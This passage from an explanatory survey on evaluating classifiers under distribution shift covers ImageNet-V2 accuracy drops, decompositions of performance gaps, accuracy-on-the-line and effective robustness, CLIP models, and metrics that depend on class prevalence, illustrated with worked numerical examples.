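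Engstrom and colleagues also describe two biases that they did not model. Some annotators accept more images than others regardless of content, which adds further noise. Annotators' standards may also have changed between the two collections. The original images had to meet the standards both when ImageNet was new and in the replication, while the new images only had to meet the later ones. Correcting for either bias would probably shrink the drop further.

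Selection frequency is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of images with several objects. Annotators readily confirm that the labelled object is present, but a model that must give a single answer may name one of the others. Two test sets with equal selection frequencies can therefore differ in difficulty.

### People as a comparison

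If the new images are harder for everyone, people should also score lower on them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this on themselves. Five of them trained on other ImageNet images and then labelled 1,000 images from each test set in random order, choosing among all 1,000 classes. They had a written guide and 100 example images per class. An answer from a person or a model counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

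| | All images | Objects only | Images that people labelled quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 → 75.7 | 82.5 → 72.8 | 86.8 → 79.6 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 → 88.3 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 94.9 → 91.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 → 89.6 | 95.0 → 89.1 | 96.2 → 92.3 |
| Average of the five people | 95.2 → 94.6 | 98.4 → 97.9 | 98.8 → 98.5 |

Each person's two scores were within one point of each other, while all the models lost between five and eight points. Starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because FixRes and the average person began at almost the same level. Three of the five people had worked on the valid labels for these images, and they waited six months to limit what they might remember. The other two had never seen the images, and their scores were just as stable.

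With 1,000 images per test set, the margin of error for one person's change is about two points, so people may have lost slightly more than the averages suggest. That would still be much less than the models lost.

This can be reconciled with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that annotators selected the new images less often. Those annotators were quickly checking a grid of 48 images, while the trained labellers took a median of 26 seconds per image and as long as 40 minutes on one. The new images can be harder to recognise at a glance and still be recognisable to someone who takes the time. Shankar and colleagues leave open whether people with less training would also do equally well on both sets.

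The human scores show that the new images contain enough information for about 95% accuracy, so a perfect classifier would not lose six points. But people have seen objects all their lives, so their scores don't show what a model could learn from ImageNet's training images.

The last column of the table roughly matches images by difficulty. It includes only images with a median labelling time of at most a minute, 756 from the original test and 714 from the new one. The drop for FixRes shrinks from 5.9 points to 3.9, and the drop for AdvProp from 5.3 to 3.6. Labelling time is also noisy, so the new images that pass this filter may still be somewhat harder than the original ones.

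### Labels that limit the score

Faulty or incomplete labels limit the accuracy a model can reach, and if that limit is lower on the new test, even a perfect model has a gap. Suppose that a tenth of the original images and a fifth of the new ones show two equally prominent objects, but only one is labelled as correct. A model that recognises every object still has to guess which one was labelled, so it scores 95% on the original test and 90% on the new one.

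Such errors matter most for strong models. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every remaining mistake a few top models made on a version of ImageNet that already accepted several labels per image. Nearly half of these supposed mistakes were correct. *Are we done with ImageNet?* collected new labels for the original test images and found that recent models had improved much less on these than on the old labels.

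Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that much of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 arises because many images have more than one valid label. Across the 315 models they tested, the drop ranged from about 6 to 14 points when only one label per image was accepted, and from 0 to 11 when any valid label counted. In the second case, 78 models lost less than one point. About 16% of the original images had more than one valid label, compared with 48% of the ImageNet-V2 images.

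The difference between 16% and 48% is doubtful, however, because the labels come from two separate projects. Those for the original images come from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, and those for the new images come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024). If the second project accepted labels more readily, more answers on the new images would count as correct, and the drop would shrink for that reason alone. Shankar and colleagues applied one procedure to samples from both test sets and found multiple labels on 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones. With their consistent labels, models still lost five to eight points.

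Anzaku and colleagues also compare images with the same number of labels. This removes the effect of one set having more multi-label images, though it can't correct for different labelling standards. Models still tend to recover fewer of the valid labels on ImageNet-V2, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that models on average do equally well or better there.

Accepting every valid label takes several points off the 11.7-point drop, and adjusting for selection frequency takes off about eight. These corrections should not be added together, because both may correct for some of the same ambiguous images, and subtracting both could count those images twice.

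### Changed inputs or changed labels

The corrections so far use difficulty measures chosen for one test set. A more general approach attributes part of a performance drop to a change in the inputs, P(X), and part to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y | X). It requires enough labelled target data to test the model, but does not require enough to train a new one.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the fact that researchers can only compare the two relationships on inputs that occur in both places. If the source has no patients over 80, its data can't show whether the labels of such patients have changed. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both the source and the target. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input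 in the source and the target, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The rise in error from source to target is then the sum of three changes:

- **More of the hard familiar inputs:** error on the shared inputs with source labels − error on the source
- **Changed relationship:** error on the shared inputs with target labels − error on the shared inputs with source labels
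- **Unfamiliar inputs:** error on the target − error on the shared inputs with target labels

Suppose the classifier with 90% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy sees three kinds of image and cannot distinguish between images of the same kind.

| Kind of image | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Error with source labels | Error with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
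| Clear | 60% | 30% | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| Blurred | 40% | 40% | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| From a new scanner | 0% | 30% | 0% | unknown | 40% |

The error is 10% on the source and 25% on the target. On the shared distribution it is 12% with source labels and 17% with target labels. Of the 15-point increase, 2 points therefore come from more blurred images, 5 from the changed relationship between images and labels, and 8 from unfamiliar images.

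In practice, researchers can't list every kind of input, so Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the source or the target. Using equal numbers of examples from each, they weight every source example by its predicted probability of coming from the target, and every target example by its predicted probability of coming from the source. Examples the classifier is unsure about get substantial weight in both groups, while those that clearly belong to one group get almost none.

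The method requires *overlap* between the inputs from the two places. If the classifier can always tell the places apart, there are no shared inputs to compare. Even with some overlap, the method can't show why the model makes errors on inputs that occur only in the target. The 40% error on images from the new scanner could come from their unfamiliar appearance or from different labelling, but the method attributes all of it to unfamiliar inputs.

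Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had built into census data. In one case, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia had 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. They had left education out of the model's inputs, although it affects employment and differs between the states. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

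In another case, the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population. Most of the drop in accuracy came from inputs unlike the training data, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, more of the drop came from inputs that were hard but resembled the training data. Giving the older people more weight was then enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

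Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so for images Cai and colleagues compare the model's internal features instead of the pixels, which makes the result depend on the model. They examined a method that trains a satellite-image classifier to produce features that look the same for source and target images. As intended, less of the classifier's drop in performance came from changed features, but more came from a changed relationship between features and labels. It did no better on the target images than a classifier with ordinary training.

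The correction for ImageNet-V2 works similarly, but uses selection frequency instead of the full image. Of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy, 8.1 points come from a change in how common each selection frequency is, and the other 3.6 come from lower accuracy on images with the same selection frequency.

### Several changes at once

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop in performance among any number of changes. They estimate the model's performance with each combination of changes, then average each change's effect over all the orders in which the changes could occur. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, where it sets each player's share of a joint result.

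The order matters even with two changes. Suppose the target has no images from the new scanner, 30% of its images are clear and 70% are blurred, and the error rates for clear and blurred images are the same as before.

| What has changed | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| Inputs only | 16.0% |
| Labels only | 14.8% |
| Both | 21.4% |

Changing the inputs adds 6.0 points if it comes first and 6.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6.3 points. Changing the labels adds 4.8 points if it comes first and 5.4 if it comes second, so its share is 5.1 points. The two shares add up to the full rise of 11.4 points.

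Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing combinations by reweighting source examples, which assumes that everything in the target also occurs in the source. The new-scanner example would break this assumption.

They also need to know which variables cause which. For example, a hospital may see more sick patients because the disease rate is higher, while the disease looks the same in each of them. Dividing the drop between P(X) and P(Y | X) would then split a single cause in two, because both change when the disease rate does. Zhang and colleagues show that the same drop can have different explanations depending on the direction of cause, which generally can't be determined from the data alone.

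In one test, researchers trained a model on intensive-care patients in the American Midwest, after removing some older patients from the data, and used it to predict deaths in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to age, and adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%.

They also applied the method to the tumour images in Camelyon17, using simple classifiers trained on features from an existing network. It attributed most of the drop in accuracy between hospitals to changed images rather than changed labelling. But changed images aren't necessarily harder, because a model trained at the new hospital might classify them accurately. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, adding the single slide to the training data recovered about half of the drop, so at least that part came from the model's unfamiliarity with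 the images.

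## Measuring robustness against a trend line across many models

The corrections for difficulty are meant to explain one model's drop in accuracy. Researchers can also compare that drop with other models' drops on the same data, without explaining the cause. This comparison can be quite precise because the accuracies of very different models often follow a simple pattern.

### Accuracy on the line

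Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, both on the log-odds scale. Of the 204 models, 78 were standard, meaning they were trained on the usual ImageNet data without any robustness technique. On ImageNet-V2, the standard models lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² of 1.00 after rounding). The fit was looser on other test sets, such as ObjectNet (0.95) and a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly (0.83).

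In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern and looked for it more widely, using over 3,000 trained models. They used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy to the matching point on a normal distribution and, like log-odds, stretches differences near 0 and 1. Some of their results are below.

| Training data | OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replica of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
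| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Worst region in later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects whose pose the model estimates | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
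| iWildCam only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods lie on the same line as modern neural networks. Training a network for longer, giving it more data from the same source or changing its size moves it along the line but not off it.

Older theory does not predict such precise trend lines. It bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by some measure of distance between the distributions, so it allows any OOD accuracy within a band around the ID accuracy. The observed lines are precise even though they lie well below the line of equal accuracy.

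Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line arises. There are two equally common classes, whose inputs are scattered around the centres μ and −μ with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier weights the input features by a vector θ. The probit of its accuracy is then the distance from each centre to the decision boundary, measured in units of the spread:

probit(ID) = θ·μ / (σ|θ|)

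Suppose a shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also adds to μ a step of length β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|)

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. The last term varies between classifiers but is close to zero, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of it. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets about 82% OOD, and one with 75% gets about 68%.

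Under this model, the linear trend should fail if pretraining on other data gives a classifier information about Δ, or if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses a Δ that hurts some more than others. It should also fail if the shift changes the shape of the scatter as well as its size. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction by adding two kinds of random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. Noise that was equally strong in every direction gave an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same pattern of variation as the images.

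### Effective robustness and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues use the line as the standard for judging a model:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the model's ID accuracy

A harder test set lowers the comparison models' accuracy too, so this measure excludes difficulty that affects all models alike, along with any failure to generalise that they all share. A model with zero effective robustness may therefore still generalise badly, though no worse than the others. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but even the models with the highest effective robustness in this study were far from equal accuracy on the two.

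A published fit shows how this differs from measuring the gap. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, used the accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected to fit a line for the average over five shifted versions of ImageNet:

predicted log-odds(OOD) = 0.76 × log-odds(ID) − 1.49

For a model with 75% ID accuracy, the log-odds are ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. The formula gives −0.66, which converts back to 34.2% accuracy. The table shows three models that lie exactly on the line.

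| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| OOD accuracy | 23.5% | 34.2% | 54.5% |
| Absolute drop | 36.5 points | 40.8 points | 35.5 points |
| Percentage drop | 61% | 54% | 39% |
| Error ratio | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Log-odds difference | 1.59 | 1.75 | 2.02 |
| Effective robustness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model 3 looks the most robust by percentage drop and the least robust by error ratio, yet all three models perform exactly as the trend line predicts. If a paper introduced model 3 and reported that the percentage drop had fallen from 61% to 39%, it would be describing what usually happens when a classifier gets more accurate. The log-odds difference also changes. It would be constant only if the line had a slope of 1, which is roughly the case for ImageNet-V2.

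The slope and intercept apply only on the scale used for the original fit. On the probit scale, they would predict 10% for model 1 instead of 23.5%. Effective robustness is measured in percentage points, although the line is straight only in log-odds. An advantage of 0.3 in log-odds adds about seven points at a predicted accuracy of 54.5%, but only about one point at 95%. Models with predicted accuracies near 100% can therefore show less effective robustness.

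Taori and colleagues add another measure, for techniques that are meant to make a model more robust:

relative robustness = OOD accuracy with the technique − OOD accuracy of the same model without it

Either measure can mislead on its own. Replacing model 2 with model 3 raises OOD accuracy by 20.3 points, so the relative robustness is large, but the effective robustness is still zero. Any technique that raises ID accuracy as much as this replacement does should produce the same OOD gain.

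The reverse happened with adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it. One test compared a classifier's accuracy on single video frames with its accuracy when scored on its worst prediction among the neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they did worse on the neighbouring frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. The training had lowered their single-frame accuracy so much that the line predicted even worse results.

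Taori and colleagues therefore count a technique as useful only if its values on both measures are positive, and few models met this condition. The only approach that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and it did not always work. Several models trained on much more data had an effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, had −0.2.

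### The case of CLIP

CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions, later produced much larger values. They can classify an image *zero-shot*, without training on labelled examples of the task, by comparing it with phrases such as "an image of a lion". Crabbé and colleagues list accuracies for differently trained versions of one network, ResNet-50. The last two columns show the results of applying their trend line to these accuracies.

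| Training | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| CLIP on OpenAI's data, zero-shot | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 points |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76% | 43% | 35% | 8 points |
| CLIP on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned photographs, zero-shot | 32% | 18% | 11% | 7 points |
| CLIP on ImageNet images with their original titles, zero-shot | 25% | 9% | 9% | 0 |

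The last row suggests that CLIP's robustness comes from its training data rather than from learning to match images with captions, since a model trained the same way on ImageNet images has no effective robustness. The YFCC-15M model has seven points of effective robustness, but it classifies only 18% of the shifted images correctly, while the ordinary network classifies 30% correctly and is therefore the better choice for those images.

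Fine-tuning reduces the OpenAI model's robustness from 21 points to 8, but lowers its accuracy on the shifted images by only one point. Nearly all of the loss in robustness arises because the model's ImageNet accuracy rose by 16 points, which raised the line's prediction for the shifted images from 23% to 35%. The loss reflects a real change in how the two accuracies relate, but does not mean that accuracy collapsed on the shifted data.

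### Which models define the line

A model's height above the trend line also depends on which models are used to fit the line. On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from networks trained only on the camera images. A pretrained network can therefore stand out from networks trained only on those images while being typical of pretrained networks. On CIFAR-10.2 and the FMoW satellite images, fine-tuned pretrained networks lie on the same line as the other models, so the choice of models matters much less.

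The way a test set is built can also bend the trend line. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 perform close to chance on these images, while accuracy rises steeply among the better models, so they fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50. A single line would give some models positive or negative effective robustness only because the true trend is bent.

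### More than one in-distribution test

The ImageNet test is not really in-distribution for a CLIP model that has never trained on ImageNet, and this can change which models appear more robust. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet as the ID test, the line for the YFCC models was mostly above the line for the ImageNet models. With held-out YFCC images as the ID test, the order was reversed.

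Suppose a model trained on dataset A scores 80% on A and 60% on B, while a model trained on B scores 60% on A and 80% on B. Both score 65% on the OOD test. If A is the ID test, the model trained on B looks more robust because it has the same OOD score despite a lower ID score. If B is the ID test, the model trained on A looks more robust. Each model gains an apparent advantage when the ID test does not match its training data.

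Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once:

predicted log-odds(OOD) = w₁ × log-odds(ID₁) + w₂ × log-odds(ID₂) + b

The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the height above it. Estimating the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b required models with many combinations of the two accuracies, so the researchers trained some models on parts of one dataset and others on mixtures of two. They created test labels for YFCC-15M and LAION, another collection of captioned images, by automatically matching captions with the names of ImageNet classes, because neither dataset has class labels.

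They measured effective robustness on four OOD tests: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), and ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions). These are the averages in percentage points.

| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only ID test | Both ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
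| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet models start below zero because Shi and colleagues fitted a single line to all the models, whereas Taori fitted a line to standard ImageNet models only. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than either group's value. It shrinks from 11.0 points to almost nothing for LAION, and from 4.2 points to 0.7 for YFCC. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10.2, the effective robustness of models trained on ImageNet similarly fell from 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only ID test to 0.6 when ImageNet was included.

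Adding a second predictor to a formula never worsens its fit to its own data, so a better fit alone would prove little. But some of the improvements are very large. For the models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, the average prediction error on ImageNet-R fell from 9.2 points to 1.3.

Shi and colleagues also tested models that were not used in the fit. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Results for fine-tuned models were less clear. The error on sketches rose from 4.8 points to 7.5 for LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way. Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning kept 4.7 of its 8.3 points. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion about these averaged models, because their training distribution is unclear.

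A CLIP model trained on LAION can still do much better on sketches than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score, and Crabbé and colleagues keep ImageNet as their starting point because they want to explain that difference. The plane shows that the LAION model's accuracy on its own kind of data largely predicts the advantage. If LAION contains many drawings, for example, a model trained on it will do well both on held-out LAION images and on ImageNet-Sketch. Whether this is robustness depends on whether the sketches were ever out-of-distribution for that model, which Shi and colleagues themselves question. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found that recent methods do well on test data that pretraining has prepared them for and struggle on the rest.

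When models have different training data, a single line can show which model does better on the new images than would be expected from its ImageNet score, but not that one training method generalises better than another. Comparing training methods requires an in-distribution (ID) test for each training set, and many developers of large models keep their training data private.

### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

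The trend line may not slope upwards. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a classifier trained on photographs that show most cows on pasture and most camels on sand, so it labels any animal on grass as a cow. A link between a feature and a label is a *spurious correlation* if it does not hold elsewhere. Relying on the grass raises accuracy on photographs similar to the training set and lowers it on photographs of cows on sand.

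Gagnon-Audet and colleagues designed artificial signals that illustrate the trade-off. A model that always follows the high-frequency peak scores 75% both ID and OOD. One that follows each peak on half of the signals scores 80% ID and 42.5% OOD, and one that always follows the low-frequency peak scores 85% ID and 10% OOD. Across these models, the OOD score falls by 6.5 points for every point the ID score rises.

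Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose on Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues had already reported no clear trend line on this dataset, since models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes over the data. They did this with ten new seeds, for a total of 1,000 models. Within nearly every one of the ten networks, more passes raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

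The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so they also trained 24 versions of the last layer at a time, with a penalty that pushed the versions to rely on different features. These models covered a much wider range. In some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the model with the best ID accuracy was not the best choice for the new hospital.

A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues included Camelyon17 and reported no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues reproduced that result from their own data by keeping only the models with ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies.

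For example, suppose one network goes from 96% ID and 80% OOD accuracy after one training pass to 97% and 76% after ten, while another goes from 96% and 90% to 97% and 86%. Both gain one ID point and lose four OOD points. Someone who tests only the final versions sees that both have 97% ID accuracy, with OOD accuracies of 76% and 86%, and has no reason to suspect a trade-off. Testing more architectures may not help, because different architectures often learn to rely on the same features.

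The result comes from one dataset, and the clearest evidence comes from models that a special method made unusually diverse. It still shows that a trade-off is possible on real images and that a standard selection of models can miss it. A high R² wouldn't rule out a trade-off. If the models range from 30% to 95% accuracy, the overall trend can be almost perfect while the few best models follow a different one.

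Noisy labels are another possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels together with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to reverse the correlation. To memorise a wrongly labelled example, a model must distinguish it from similar, correctly labelled ones, and it can use nuisance features to do so. This may do little harm on familiar data but a lot when those features change. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

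### Opposite trends within one test set

A trend line that rises for a whole test set can also hide one that falls for part of it. Suppose a weaker model has 70% ID accuracy and a stronger one has 90%, and the OOD test has two parts.

| | Share of the OOD test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Part 2 | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Whole test | 100% | 58% | 71% |

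The stronger model is 13 points better overall but worse on most of the images.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing benchmarks for such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to look for a subset of a given size on which the models' ID and OOD accuracies had the lowest possible correlation, ideally a negative one. The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

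| Dataset | Full OOD test | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: is there any abnormality? | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one of two test hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS: objects in photographs from four collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita: animals at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
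| PACS: objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 for the full test and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000.

A search for a negative correlation might find one by chance, since any two models disagree on some images. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the two groups had entirely different architectures. Random subsets had a positive correlation, like the full test. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the search had not simply selected difficult images.

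These checks show that stronger models share certain errors, but not why. Systematic labelling errors could have the same effect, because a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. But among zero-shot vision-language models, those with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate on the selected images, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. If the labels were wrong, the better models should have done worse. The failures may instead come from training on the ID data, but Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust to spurious correlations, because both sets of images may be new to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

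It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of the images had a label for certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full test set. For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models propose descriptions, but the results were inconsistent. A hospital can't easily act on a failure that affects most of its X-rays if nobody can describe the affected ones.

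### What a strong line shows about a benchmark

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a strong rising line casts doubt on the many benchmarks meant to test whether models avoid spurious correlations. If relying on these correlations did harm on the OOD test, models that gained ID accuracy from them should lose OOD accuracy, and the line would not rise strongly. They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably reveal such reliance, and these conditions rule out a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Most leading benchmarks show that correlation. This could explain why ordinary training often does as well on them as methods designed to ignore spurious features, since the benchmarks give those methods little chance to show a benefit.

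The scope of this argument depends on how varied the tested models are. Suppose every model follows the background on a fifth of the images, where it is always right ID and always wrong OOD. A model that gets 75% of the other images right then scores 80% ID and 60% OOD, and one that gets 87.5% of them right scores 90% and 70%. The scores fall exactly on a rising line, but only because every model loses the same 20 points OOD by following the background. A model that ignored the background and got 87.5% of all images right would be 20 points above the line. In this case the benchmark does test for spurious features, and effective robustness would reveal the better model.

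The main reason to take the line seriously is how often it appears. Miller and colleagues found it for replicas, artificial changes and real applications, and across methods with little in common. Someone choosing among ordinarily trained models without labelled data from the new source can therefore do well by picking the one with the best ID score. An average over the whole OOD test is also a reasonable measure for a user who will meet the same mixture of images. Some researchers go further and argue that a feature isn't spurious if it helps on average both ID and OOD. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the average can hide harm to particular groups, for example when a recommendation system links occupations with gender.

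Most of the critics accept that the line exists for the models and tests studied. They dispute the advice to concentrate on ID accuracy, which assumes that future models and shifts will resemble those already tested. Miller and colleagues themselves leave open whether improving ID accuracy is the best or only way to improve OOD accuracy.

Effective robustness needs a line that fits well. On Camelyon17, models with the same ID accuracy can differ by 45 points at the new hospital, so a model's height above the line mostly reflects scatter. Shi and colleagues suggest using their method only where the fit is good enough. Testing the fit normally takes labelled OOD data, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a check without labels, based on how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. If ID and OOD agreement follow a line across many pairs, ID and OOD accuracy usually do too.

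## Metrics that change with the make-up of the test set

When positive cases are rare, researchers often report gaps in precision, the F1 score or average precision instead of accuracy. These metrics change with the share of positive cases in the test set, even if the classifier does as well on each class as before. A gap in one of them may therefore only mean that the new test set has a different mix of cases.

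### One classifier at two hospitals

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the patients who have a disease (its true-positive rate) and 10% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). One hospital tests it on 1,000 patients, half of them sick. The classifier flags 450 sick patients and 50 healthy ones, so its *precision*, the share of flagged patients who are sick, is 450/500, or 0.90. A second hospital tests it on 1,000 patients, of whom only 5% are sick. The classifier flags 45 of the 50 sick patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so its precision is 45/140, or 0.32.

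The F1 score combines precision with the true-positive rate, which is also known as recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It falls from 0.90 to 0.47, a percentage drop of 47%, with no change in the classifier.

The table adds four other metrics. Its scores are based on the assumption that the classifier gives flagged patients a 90% probability of disease and everyone else 10%. These probabilities are correct at the first hospital. The chance level is the best expected score for someone who knows the prevalence but never looks at the patients.

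| Metric | 50% sick | 5% sick | Chance level at 50% | Chance level at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Average precision | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is an average of the success rates on the two classes, weighted by prevalence:

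accuracy = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Accuracy stays at 90% here only because the classifier is equally good on both classes. The accuracy of a classifier that flags 70% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones would rise from 82.5% to about 94%, so it would seem to do better at the second hospital. Labelling every patient there healthy would give 95% accuracy, which is higher than either classifier's.

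Precision falls because there are more healthy patients to flag by mistake and fewer sick ones to find. F1 and average precision also fall because they are calculated from precision. The AUC is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half, so it doesn't depend on how many patients of each kind there are.

Calibration error is the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. At the second hospital, 32% of the flagged patients are sick instead of 90%, and 0.6% of the others are sick instead of 10%. The chance level is zero, because a model that gives every patient the same correct average risk is perfectly calibrated, even though it is useless.

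### Reweighting to a common prevalence

If only the prevalence differs, a simple correction makes the scores comparable. Precision at any reference prevalence π₀ follows from the two rates:

precision at π₀ = TPR × π₀ / (TPR × π₀ + FPR × (1 − π₀))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) gets the same result by giving each false positive a weight. To convert the second hospital's results to a prevalence of 50%, each false positive counts as 1/19. The 95 false positives then count as 5, and precision is 45/50, or 0.90 again. The same weights on the healthy patients also restore accuracy, F1 and average precision to their values at the first hospital, while the AUC needs no correction.

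Reweighting also brings the calibration error back to zero, but the second hospital's patients still get the wrong probabilities. Multiplying the predicted odds of disease by 1/19 corrects them. A prediction of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 32%, which is the actual frequency of disease among flagged patients there.

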